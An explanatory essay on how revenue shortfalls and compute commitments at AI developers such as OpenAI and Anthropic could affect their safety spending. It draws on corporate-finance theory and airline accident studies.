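# Financial pressure on AI developers when revenue lags capability and investment

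## How AI developers are financed and how far revenue falls short

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Training and running these models takes enormous computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to buy far more of it than their present sales could pay for. Investors, lenders and business partners make up the difference. A developer's revenue shortfall is the gap between its revenue and its total spending, including future spending it has promised. The shortfall matters for AI safety because the executives who have to close it also decide how long to test a model before release, how much to spend on safety research and how strictly to apply the company's own rules.

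### What the money buys

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to figures from its audited accounts published by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, which covers the long computing runs that train new models, the smaller experiments to find out what is worth training, and the researchers' pay. Another $7.5 billion went on "cost of revenue", which for an AI company is mostly the computing needed to answer users' requests. Sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion and administration $1.57 billion.

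Most of this spending is on computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $17.2 billion in 2025, half of everything it spent. Of that, $10.59 billion fell under research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training. Even if OpenAI had spent nothing on research that year and relied on its existing models, its remaining costs would have exceeded its revenue by about $1.7 billion.

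Staff are expensive too, though much of their pay is in shares rather than cash. OpenAI's stock-based pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

### Where the money comes from

Developers earn revenue from subscriptions, usage-based fees from businesses and, in OpenAI's case, more recently from advertising. Most users pay nothing. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in mid-2026 but only about 50 million paying subscribers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

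Selling shares to investors has covered most of the rest. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The sale raised $93.5 billion, the most of any such offering in history, and $91.6 billion of it went to the company, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately at the same time. Early shareholders received little of the money from the public sale because they offered only 24 million shares, while the company offered 801 million new ones, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a share sale.

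Debt has provided less of the funding so far, though both companies plan to use it. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

The companies that sell computing to frontier developers also invest in them. inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, a page for investors, describes an April 2026 deal in which Amazon promised to buy up to $25 billion more of Anthropic's equity, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Some of Amazon's investment therefore returns to it as cloud revenue. Anthropic gets computing in exchange, but an investor of this sort is also investing to sell capacity, and might lose interest if it could sell that capacity elsewhere.

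Partners also bear most of the construction costs. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), the data centers are on other companies' balance sheets, and Anthropic's promise to pay allows those companies to finance them.

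Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, which trains its own models, pay for AI largely out of businesses that already make money, chiefly advertising. In their annual reports for 2024, before the heaviest AI spending, Alphabet reported a net profit of about $100 billion and Meta about $62 billion. Their shareholders may object to the cost of AI, and either company may borrow to spread it over time, but neither has to find new investors to keep training models.

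### How to read the accounts

News reports about AI developers mix several measures of money coming in and going out, and the measures can differ by tens of billions of dollars for the same company in the same period.

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a year. Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to say which it uses. The choice matters for a growing company. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion annualized, yet it told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Presumably that figure is based on the last weeks of the quarter.

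A second ambiguity is whether reported revenue includes the full value of sales through partners. In September 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was widely said to be $70 billion, but in October the company gave a figure of about $50 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, wrote that many people took the drop as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had claimed. Sources told Axios that October that someone had adjusted the $70 billion upward to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of those sales, as Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. If the sources are right, the drop does not reflect a loss of customers, and comparisons of the two companies' reported revenue overstate Anthropic's lead.

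An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. For the third quarter of 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion at OpenAI, and the Financial Times reported about $13.5 billion. The figures differ because the smaller one is an "adjusted" loss, which leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter includes stock pay, so the comparable figure for OpenAI is $13.5 billion. Excluding stock pay, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic made a profit of 15 cents.

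Cash burn is the cash a company uses up in a period beyond what its business brings in. It can be much smaller than the operating loss, because paying staff in shares uses no cash and because a company can record a cost before it pays the bill. OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025 according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Its operating loss that year was $20.9 billion. (TechSpot gives $8 billion as the "underlying" loss for 2025, which fits the cash burn and not the operating loss.)

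Net loss often makes the headlines, but it is close to useless as a sign of trouble at these companies. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that the investor can later swap for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the shares it will have to hand over, and accounting rules require it to record that increase as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. The loss therefore grows as the company's prospects improve. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's business generated $3.9 billion of cash in those six months. OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025 was likewise due in large part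 to a $41.6 billion charge of this kind, which came with its conversion to a for-profit company.

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent computing capacity in future years, often binding the buyer whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on these terms, though it pays only as they deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Such commitments do not appear in operating losses or cash burn until the capacity arrives, so a developer can look healthy on both measures while taking on obligations many times larger than its sales.

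### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's expectations. Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes this partly to the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. The plateau hardly affects OpenAI's forecast for 2026. Annualized revenue of $50 billion comes to $12.5 billion a quarter, which is close to the roughly $13 billion the company expects for the fourth quarter and enough to bring the year's total to about $35 billion. The plateau is a bigger problem for the 2027 forecast of $105 billion, which would require revenue to average about twice its present pace over the whole year.

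According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than the $25 billion it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. But a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. 杨 puts its cash at the end of September at more than $100 billion, so the larger figure may include assets other than cash.

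New money is coming in slowly. OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It has since cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and still had to give investors more time to decide. AI share prices are falling, and Anthropic's recent offering lets investors compare OpenAI with a rival that has higher revenue and far smaller losses. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improves quickly.

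In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a presentation the company prepared in July gave a total of about $856 billion. The July total covered "infrastructure" as well as computing, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. The usual figure for OpenAI's commitments through 2030 is about $750 billion. OpenAI's forecast of its total cash burn from 2026 to 2030 fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though the computing total was growing. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction, which lets spending rise without OpenAI's own cash running down at the same rate.

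Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year before. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from 144% in the previous quarter. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a $567 million loss. It attributed most of the change to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Despite the loss, the business brought in $2.6 billion more cash than it used.

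Anthropic also has reserves that few companies can match. It reported $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The November share sale and the private raise bring the total to roughly $264 billion.

Anthropic's spending commitments are larger still. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reported that it planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. By the beginning of November, Anthropic had disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of that carries conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Perhaps three quarters of the total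 is therefore firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that the company raised the total to $900.9 billion a week later, with commitments running to 2045, $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September, and $451.6 billion expected before the end of 2030.

### Runway and required revenue

Two simple sums are useful here, and they give very different impressions.

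Runway is the time a company can go on at its present rate of burn before its reserves are gone. For OpenAI:

$130 billion ÷ $45 billion a year ≈ 2.9 years

Anthropic has no runway in this sense, since its business currently adds to its cash.

Required revenue is what a company would have to earn each year to meet its compute commitments and still have enough left for everything else. It depends on the margin one assumes:

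required revenue = yearly compute payments ÷ share of revenue that goes on compute

Suppose a developer spends half its revenue on computing, leaving the other half to cover salaries, marketing, interest and any profit. Suppose also that OpenAI's $750 billion is spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, and Anthropic's $451.6 billion over the four and a quarter years from October 2026.

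| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Compute payments to the end of 2030 | $750 billion | $452 billion |
| Average per year | $150 billion | $106 billion |
| Required revenue per year at a 50% margin | $300 billion | $213 billion |
| Latest pace of revenue per year | $50 billion | $68 billion |
| Required revenue as a multiple of that pace | 6 | about 3 |

Anthropic's annual pace here is its third-quarter revenue times four. The 50% margin is a moderate assumption for both companies. At a 25% margin, the required revenue would drop to $200 billion and $142 billion.

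OpenAI's runway lasts until the middle of 2029, which is comfortable for a company of its age, but it has to grow sixfold to reach its required revenue. The two measures differ because runway counts only today's net cash flow, and most of the promised computing has yet to arrive or be paid for. Runway is also based on the company's own forecasts, which may be wrong. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027 on revenue of $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion, it would be $55 billion below forecast. OpenAI might offset some of that by serving fewer customers. At the 2025 ratio, when serving users cost about 57 cents per dollar of revenue, burn would rise to about $64 billion and the reserve would last two years. If OpenAI had to pay for the idle computing anyway, burn would reach $95 billion and the reserve would last less than a year and a half.

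Required revenue, by contrast, overstates the shortfall. It treats commitments as fixed, although developers can renegotiate contracts, resell capacity or use termination rights where they have them. It also compares payments that mostly fall late in the decade with today's revenue. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which would meet the requirement in that year. But its plan would still need outside money. If revenue grew steadily from $105 billion in 2027 to $350 billion in 2030, it would total about $880 billion from 2026 through 2030. Spending $750 billion on computing would leave $130 billion for all other costs over those five years. In 2025 alone, OpenAI spent nearly $17 billion on things other than its payments to Microsoft. Its forecast of $278 billion in cumulative burn also implies a need for outside money.

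A company is under financial strain when it cannot be sure of funding its plans from revenue, reserves or new investors. By this definition, Anthropic was not under strain at the end of 2026, although its commitments would quickly put it under strain if growth stopped. OpenAI is closer to strain because it can pay its bills for a couple of years but cannot be sure of funding the plan it has presented to investors. Its slow funding round suggests that investors have noticed.

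### Estimates for the whole industry

In *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimated how much revenue the AI industry as a whole would need to justify its spending on data centers. He started with AI chip sales by Nvidia, the dominant supplier, which were expected to run at about $150 billion a year. He doubled that to cover buildings, energy and the other costs of a data center, then doubled it again so that companies selling AI services that run on those chips could keep a 50% gross margin. The result was $600 billion, which the chips bought in one year would have to earn over their lifetime, not necessarily within that year.

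In its September 2025 technology report, the consulting firm Bain & Company estimated that keeping up with demand for computing would take about $500 billion of data center investment each year by 2030. Based on the ratio of investment to revenue that cloud companies have been able to sustain, Bain calculated that this investment would require $2 trillion in annual revenue. It estimated that the world would fall about $800 billion short of that, even after counting the savings that AI makes possible. The revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2030 is roughly a sixth of the $2 trillion.

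Both estimates depend on ratios that could easily be off by half, and both predate the 2026 commitments. I would put little weight on the exact totals.

These figures are more useful as a check on scale. The industry needs revenue in the trillions by about 2030, and its two largest independent developers together now take in somewhat more than $100 billion a year.

### Why revenue can lag capability, and what may follow

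A better model does not automatically bring in more money. Businesses take time to reorganize work around a new tool before they will pay much for it, and most individuals are content with the free version. Prices also fall. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, and OpenAI regained momentum that summer partly through aggressive price cuts. Rivals also limit how long any lead lasts. Within weeks of GPT-6.2's weak debut, Google's Neon model was gaining market share and Amazon had released an open model that early users liked. Meanwhile, the developer has to pay for computing it ordered years in advance based on a guess about demand.

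Such a shortfall could affect safety in two opposite ways. In the pressure pathway, a developer that needs revenue sells faster, spends less time and money on safety testing, and loosens the release rules in its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. In the pullback pathway, investors lose patience and put in less money, so the developer buys less computing and its models improve more slowly, which might give safety research and regulation time to catch up. Both can happen at once or one after the other. For example, a company may weaken its safety practices to impress investors and still lose their funding.

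## Why a firm short of money may spend less on safety, or more

Economic models of how a company's finances affect the risks it takes long predate modern AI. Most start from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts. Shareholders keep whatever is left after the company has met its obligations, so they gain when it does very well. Once the company's value has fallen below what it owes, any further loss falls on others.

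### Risk-shifting

Risk-shifting means taking a riskier course of action that benefits a company's owners at its lenders' expense. Suppose a developer has a new model. If it finishes testing before release, the company will be worth 90 for certain. If it skips the tests, there is an equal chance that all goes well and the company is worth 130, or that the model fails badly and the company is worth 30. The company would then be worth 80 on average, so testing adds 10 to its total value.

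Whether the owners want to test depends on how much they owe:

| Amount owed | Owners keep if they test | Owners keep on average if they don't | Lenders get if owners test | Lenders get on average if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 15 | 90 | 65 |

Owners who owe 20 choose to test, because they would bear the whole cost of a failure. Owners who owe 100 get nothing from a tested release, since the lenders take all 90, so they lose nothing by skipping the tests for a chance at 130. Owners do better by skipping the tests once the debt exceeds 50. At a debt of 60, for example, a tested release would easily repay the lenders, but the owners would still make more on average without testing.

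Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, gave the classic account of this problem. They compared it to playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake of one's own. In their model an owner borrows first and then chooses between two projects that cost the same. The owner may pick the riskier project even if it makes the whole company less valuable, because:

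owners' gain = lenders' loss − fall in the company's total value

With a debt of 100, that is 15 = 25 − 10.

If lenders expect the owners to skip the tests, they will pay only 65 for a promise of 100, when they would have paid 90 to owners they trusted to test. The owners then bear the lost 10 through worse loan terms, so they would like a way to prove that they will test. Jensen and Meckling showed that it is worth the owners spending up to the lost value on such a guarantee, or letting the lenders do the checking if that is cheaper. An AI developer might use an outside evaluator for this. But Jensen and Meckling doubted that loan terms could remove the problem, because the terms would have to cover most of what the company does, and the lenders would end up running it.

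How often this happens is an empirical question. Jensen and Meckling quote the economists Fama and Miller, who thought such conflicts "probably unimportant" in practice because projects that raise a company's value usually help it repay its debts too. Managers may also be more careful than shareholders would like, since they would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. And the example assumes that skipping the tests brings a large reward. If it only brought the release forward by a week, the company might have little to gain from the gamble.

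### Debt overhang

Debt can also make owners turn down spending that carries no risk. Suppose a company has assets worth 90 and owes 100. A safety measure that costs 5 would raise the value of those assets by 8. If the owners pay for it, the lenders collect all 98 and the owners lose 5. The owners therefore refuse, even though the measure would create a net gain of 3.

This is debt overhang, which Myers (1976) analyzed in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*. In his simplest case, a company's whole value rests on one future investment. Without debt, the company invests whenever the result is worth more than the outlay. With debt, the result must be worth more than the outlay plus the promised debt payment.

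Even when a company is solvent, its owners may refuse to pay for a safety measure that is worth more than it costs. If a company owes 50 and is equally likely to be worth 130 or 30, a measure that costs the owners 5 might add 8 to its value in either case. The owners would receive the 8 only if the company were worth 130, because otherwise it would go to the lenders. Their average gain would be 4, which is less than the 5 they would pay. They would agree only if the chance of repaying the debt in full were above five in eight.

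Myers applied the argument to almost everything a company spends to maintain its value, including maintenance, research, recruitment and staff training. It also covers safety testing, which a developer pays for now to protect value it hopes to have later. Myers thought it practically impossible to solve the problem with a loan contract that required worthwhile spending, because limited liability protects shareholders from having to put in more money, and managers usually estimate what an investment is worth and can be as pessimistic as suits them. Safety tests would be an especially hard case, since much of their return comes from preventing accidents, which is hard to measure.

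The result depends on where the money comes from. In Myers's model, shareholders supply the outlay themselves. If the company in the last example already had 5 in cash and spent it on the measure, the owners would gain 3 in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one, so they would approve it. Debt overhang should therefore be weak at a company with a large cash reserve and stronger at one that has to raise each new sum from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic each hold more than $100 billion, so for now neither needs new investors to fund safety testing.

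Debt distorts a company's investment decision only if it is still outstanding when the company decides. If the debt falls due earlier, either the owners repay it or the lenders take over, and whoever then owns the company has a full incentive to invest.

### How far compute commitments act like debt

Myers's theory implies that a company should borrow little if most of its value lies in future opportunities, and frontier developers have raised most of their money by selling shares. Unlike lenders, shareholders are not owed a fixed amount before founders and staff get anything. Judging by conventional debt alone, OpenAI and Anthropic should have little reason to shift risk onto creditors.

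Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, and Sean puts Google's share at no less than $121.3 billion. Anthropic's income is much less certain. Businesses supply roughly 80% of its revenue, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes that revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the commitments could put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins if demand slows.

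Still, a compute commitment differs from a loan in that the developer gets computing for each payment. If it has promised to pay 100 for computing that it could use or resell for 80, its burden is closer to a debt of 20. This burden grows when demand for AI falls, because spare computing loses value just when the developer is least able to pay. If the same capacity would then fetch only 40, the debt-like part triples to 60.

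Some of these commitments are barely binding. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, but inter.capital notes that either side can leave at 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. Leaving quickly would bring other costs, which the financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimates at $3 billion to $5 billion. The clause also lets SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with Anthropic, withdraw the capacity.

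At present valuations, these obligations give owners little reason to gamble. Anthropic filed to go public at a valuation of $965 billion, according to inter.capital. Shareholders would be foolish to risk that much to escape part of a computing bill. If the valuation fell by three quarters while the commitments stayed in place, their incentive would be much closer to that of the owners who owe 100.

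A fundraising target may matter sooner than debt. Suppose the developer in the first example owes nothing but will run out of money unless new investors join, and they will join only if the company is worth more than 100. A tested release leaves it worth 90, and the funding round fails. An untested release gives it an even chance of being worth 130. If a failed round would leave the existing owners with almost nothing, they have the same reason to skip the tests as owners with a debt of 100. This extends Jensen and Meckling's reasoning beyond the case they analyzed, but it fits a company like OpenAI, which has little debt and has had trouble persuading investors to accept its valuation.

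### The judgment-proof problem

So far the losers have been lenders and investors, who can at least demand better terms. An accident may also hurt people who have no contract with the company. The law can make the company pay for the damage, but only up to what it has. A party that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, asked how much care such a party would take. If it is neutral toward risk and always liable for accidents it causes, it chooses x to minimize

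x + p(x) · min(H, A)

Here x is what the firm spends on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each further dollar reduces it by less. H is the harm an accident would do, and A is the value of the assets the firm could lose. An accident would cost the firm min(H, A), the smaller of the two, because a court can award H but cannot collect more than A.

The firm increases its spending on care, x, until another dollar reduces its expected liability by just one dollar. As long as the potential harm, H, is below the firm's assets, A, greater harm means greater liability, so the firm takes more care. Once H exceeds A, any accident takes everything the firm has, so further increases in H don't lead it to take more care.

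To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a firm has $250 billion in assets and spends x billion dollars on safety. Its probability of an accident is p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), which is 10% if it spends nothing.

| Harm from an accident | Care the firm chooses | Resulting chance of an accident | Care that would minimize the total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $1 billion | 5% | $1 billion |
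| $250 billion | $4 billion | 2% | $4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4 billion | 2% | $9 billion |
| $4 trillion | $4 billion | 2% | $19 billion |

If the firm's assets shrank to $40 billion, it would spend only $1 billion on care, even to prevent a $4 trillion accident. With assets below $10 billion, it would spend nothing. Shavell proved more generally that a firm with few enough assets takes no care, and that above that point care rises with its assets.

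He also showed that such a firm may take up activities it should have left alone. His example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. In the $1 trillion accident above, the firm counts a cost of $9 billion, made up of $4 billion spent on care and a 2% chance of losing $250 billion. It would therefore go ahead with a release that earned it $10 billion, even though the expected cost to everyone is $24 billion.

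Shavell assumed that taking care does not reduce the firm's assets. If care costs money, the firm would have lost some of that money in an accident anyway, which makes care slightly cheaper. He considered this effect unimportant for his main result, and it should be when the chance of an accident is 2%. The effect matters more for the choice between legal rules. Shavell found that firms take more care if they are liable only when careless than if they are always liable, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports the opposite when care costs money.

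For a frontier developer, A includes the company's whole value to its shareholders as well as its cash. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore far less judgment-proof than a small AI company, and money can improve safety by giving owners more to lose. But no company could pay for the worst accidents that AI researchers discuss. The model implies that rich and poor developers alike will take too little care to prevent harms of that size, and that a fall in a developer's value makes the problem worse.

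### Quality that buyers cannot see

Customers cannot easily tell how well a developer has tested a model before they start using it. Economists have a standard explanation of why companies maintain quality of this kind: a company that cuts corners saves money now, but loses future sales when buyers find out. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed how debt can undermine this. In simplified form, owners maintain quality as long as

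saving from cutting quality < chance buyers find out × future profit lost × share of that profit the owners expect to keep

Suppose skipping tests saves 5, buyers have an even chance of noticing, and the company would then lose future profits worth 20. Owners who expect to keep all of those profits face an expected loss of 10 if they skip the tests, so they test. If lenders have first claim on most of the money, or the company may not survive to earn it, the owners might expect to keep only 40%. Their expected loss would then be 4, so they would gain by skipping the tests. Buyers who understand this will pay less from the start, so the debt lowers the company's value even if it never skips a test.

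Some evidence for this comes from outside AI. Matsa's *Running on Empty* (2011) found that heavily indebted supermarkets ran out of stock more often, apparently to save cash for debt payments.

Maksimovic and Titman also found an exception. Debt may make a company's promise of quality more credible if its assets would sell for a good price in liquidation. Without debt, the owners could ruin the company's reputation, then sell the assets and keep proceeds that would otherwise go to lenders. Google might fit this description because it owns valuable data centers. Anthropic mostly rents its computing, so it has less to sell.

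The model covers only the aspects of quality that customers care about and eventually discover. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files. It may never learn that the developer skipped a test of whether the agent would help someone make biological weapons, and even if it did, it might not switch to another supplier. Reputation therefore protects some kinds of safety work much better than others.

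### Reasons a firm short of money may be more careful

By the same inequality, a developer might guard its reputation closely even while it loses money. Much of a frontier developer's value comes from profits it hopes to earn, so a scandal could cost it far more than a year of testing. It also has to keep persuading investors to put in more money, while a company that can live off its own profits depends less on their approval.

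Business customers add to this pressure. When a supplier fails, its customers have to replace its products, which costs them more if no rival sells anything similar. Arping and Lóránth (2002) argue in *Corporate Leverage and Product Differentiation Strategy* that companies with a lot of debt respond by making their products more like their competitors'. Customers already have this reason to doubt a financially weak developer, and a serious accident would give them another.

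Customers who can leave at any time will leave over whatever bothers them, though, and they can judge price more easily than safety. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic could just as easily respond to that threat by spending less on testing as by spending more.

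Research on lending suggests that reputation may restrain companies less when they are young or times are hard. According to *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, a borrower's reputation can take time to start restraining its behavior, so borrowers with short records need more monitoring and stricter loan terms. *Monitoring and Reputation* (1991) adds that even borrowers with good ratings need monitoring when interest rates are high or future profits look poor. OpenAI and Anthropic are young, and an investment slump would lower their expected future profits, which give them a reason to be careful.

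Scarce money can also reduce risk by stopping dangerous projects. A developer that skimps on testing does less harm if it cannot afford to train the model. Debt overhang also has this effect, because owners who refuse to pay for a safety measure will refuse a new training run for the same reason. Whether the company becomes safer depends on whether it cuts safety or training more. Lenders can also intervene directly. Harris and Raviv (1990), in *Capital Structure and the Informational Role of Debt*, describe debt as disciplining managers, because a default reveals information that managers would rather keep to themselves and lets lenders force the company to close.

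The supply of loans may also stop suddenly. In Myers's model, promising lenders more makes a company more likely to pass up good investments, which lowers its value. Beyond some point, promising higher payments brings in less money, and the company cannot borrow more at any interest rate. A developer that relied on loans might then have to cancel a project when it had expected only to pay more for it.

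More money gives a company's leaders more freedom to be cautious or to hurry. Jensen and Meckling argued that when managers own only part of a company and outside shareholders cannot watch them closely, the managers' tastes influence how the company spends its money. With plenty of cash, a cautious chief executive can delay a release for months, while a less patient one can buy more chips and release sooner, especially if a rival is close behind. A developer that doubles its safety budget may still be no safer if it also doubles its spending on capabilities, because a more powerful model may need more testing.

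### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Risk-shifting | Developers skip tests on the releases with the most to gain, shortly before a debt falls due or a funding round closes. They do not economize on safety evenly. |
| Debt overhang | Developers cut research, maintenance and training runs along with safety, mainly when new investors would have to pay. Spending recovers if suppliers renegotiate the commitments. |
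| Judgment-proof problem | Developers guard against accidents they could pay for and neglect much larger ones. Care falls when the company's value falls, even if it still has plenty of cash. |
| Hidden quality | Developers keep up reliability and other things customers notice, and cut internal testing and long-term safety research. |
| Reputation | Developers test and publish more before a share sale or a large business contract, mostly on risks that buyers and investors ask about. |
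| Scarcity | Developers cancel or shrink risky projects, while safety keeps its share of the budget or gains. |
| Freedom that comes with money | Rich developers differ widely in how careful they are, and their leaders' priorities explain more than their bank balances. |

Several of these mechanisms predict weaker safety as money runs short, so a decline in testing at one strained company would be weak evidence of which one was at work. What the company cut, and when, is more informative. A developer that drops its research on catastrophic risks but keeps testing for errors that annoy customers fits the hidden-quality model better than risk-shifting. Alphabet and Meta pay for AI largely out of profits, so if they shorten their tests as much as OpenAI does over the same period, lack of money is probably not the main cause.

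## What aviation shows about money and safety

Economists have studied the link between money and safety more closely in aviation than in almost any other industry. US airlines must disclose their finances, and investigators keep detailed records of accidents, which they define as events that kill or seriously injure someone or substantially damage the aircraft. Researchers can therefore check whether airlines become less safe when they are short of money.

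### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. Because an accident can itself reduce profits, she used the margin from the year before. In simplified form, her model was

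expected accidents = number of flights × exp(b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, how much it flew abroad, whether it operated in Alaska, and the year. She estimated b at −0.97, meaning accidents became rarer as margins rose. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, such as 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. At those rates, an airline making 100,000 flights a year would need to maintain the higher margin for about 40 years to avoid one accident.

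The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.54, and falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. But the estimated effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it harder to attribute the result to some airlines having good managers who deliver both profits and safety, although an airline's management can change over 30 years.

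The effect also seemed to depend on the airline's size. The table uses her estimates to show what happened when an airline's margin was five percentage points higher than usual.

| Flights per year | Change in accidents, 1957–86 | Change in reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | −13% | −19% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | −9% | −13% |
| Over 225,000 | −3%, not distinguishable from zero | +4% |

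Incidents are dangerous events that stop short of an accident. They are far more common than accidents, so they make statistical patterns easier to detect, but airlines have some discretion over which ones to report. The rise in incidents at large, profitable airlines may only mean that those airlines reported more of them. The accident data alone were too sparse to prove that the three groups differed.

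Rose suggested that large airlines might have easier access to money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, might watch them more closely. Smaller airlines would then have more freedom to cut back on safety. Her study left out commuter airlines for lack of data, so even its "small" airlines were fairly big.

Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes a 2005 study by Raghavan and Rhoades of 30 US airlines between 1980 and 2002. They also found more accidents at less profitable airlines. The effect was weakly significant among regional carriers, and they detected none among the major ones.

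### Debt, distress and profit targets

*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) examined quarterly data on 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987. Among the smaller airlines, higher profit margins were associated with more accidents, the opposite of the US pattern, and higher maintenance spending with fewer. The profit result may arise because an airline can increase its profit for a while by cutting maintenance, which makes profit an awkward measure of financial health.

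Airline studies' results for debt are closer to the theory of risk-shifting, in which owners gamble at their lenders' expense. According to Savage, smaller airlines with more debt relative to equity had better safety records as long as their equity was positive. Airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse records later. Dionne and colleagues concluded that debt can improve a company's investment decisions but also weakens the owners' incentive to prevent accidents. The first effect was stronger at healthy airlines and the second at troubled ones. An AI developer's total borrowing may therefore be a poor guide to its safety until its debts approach the value of the company.

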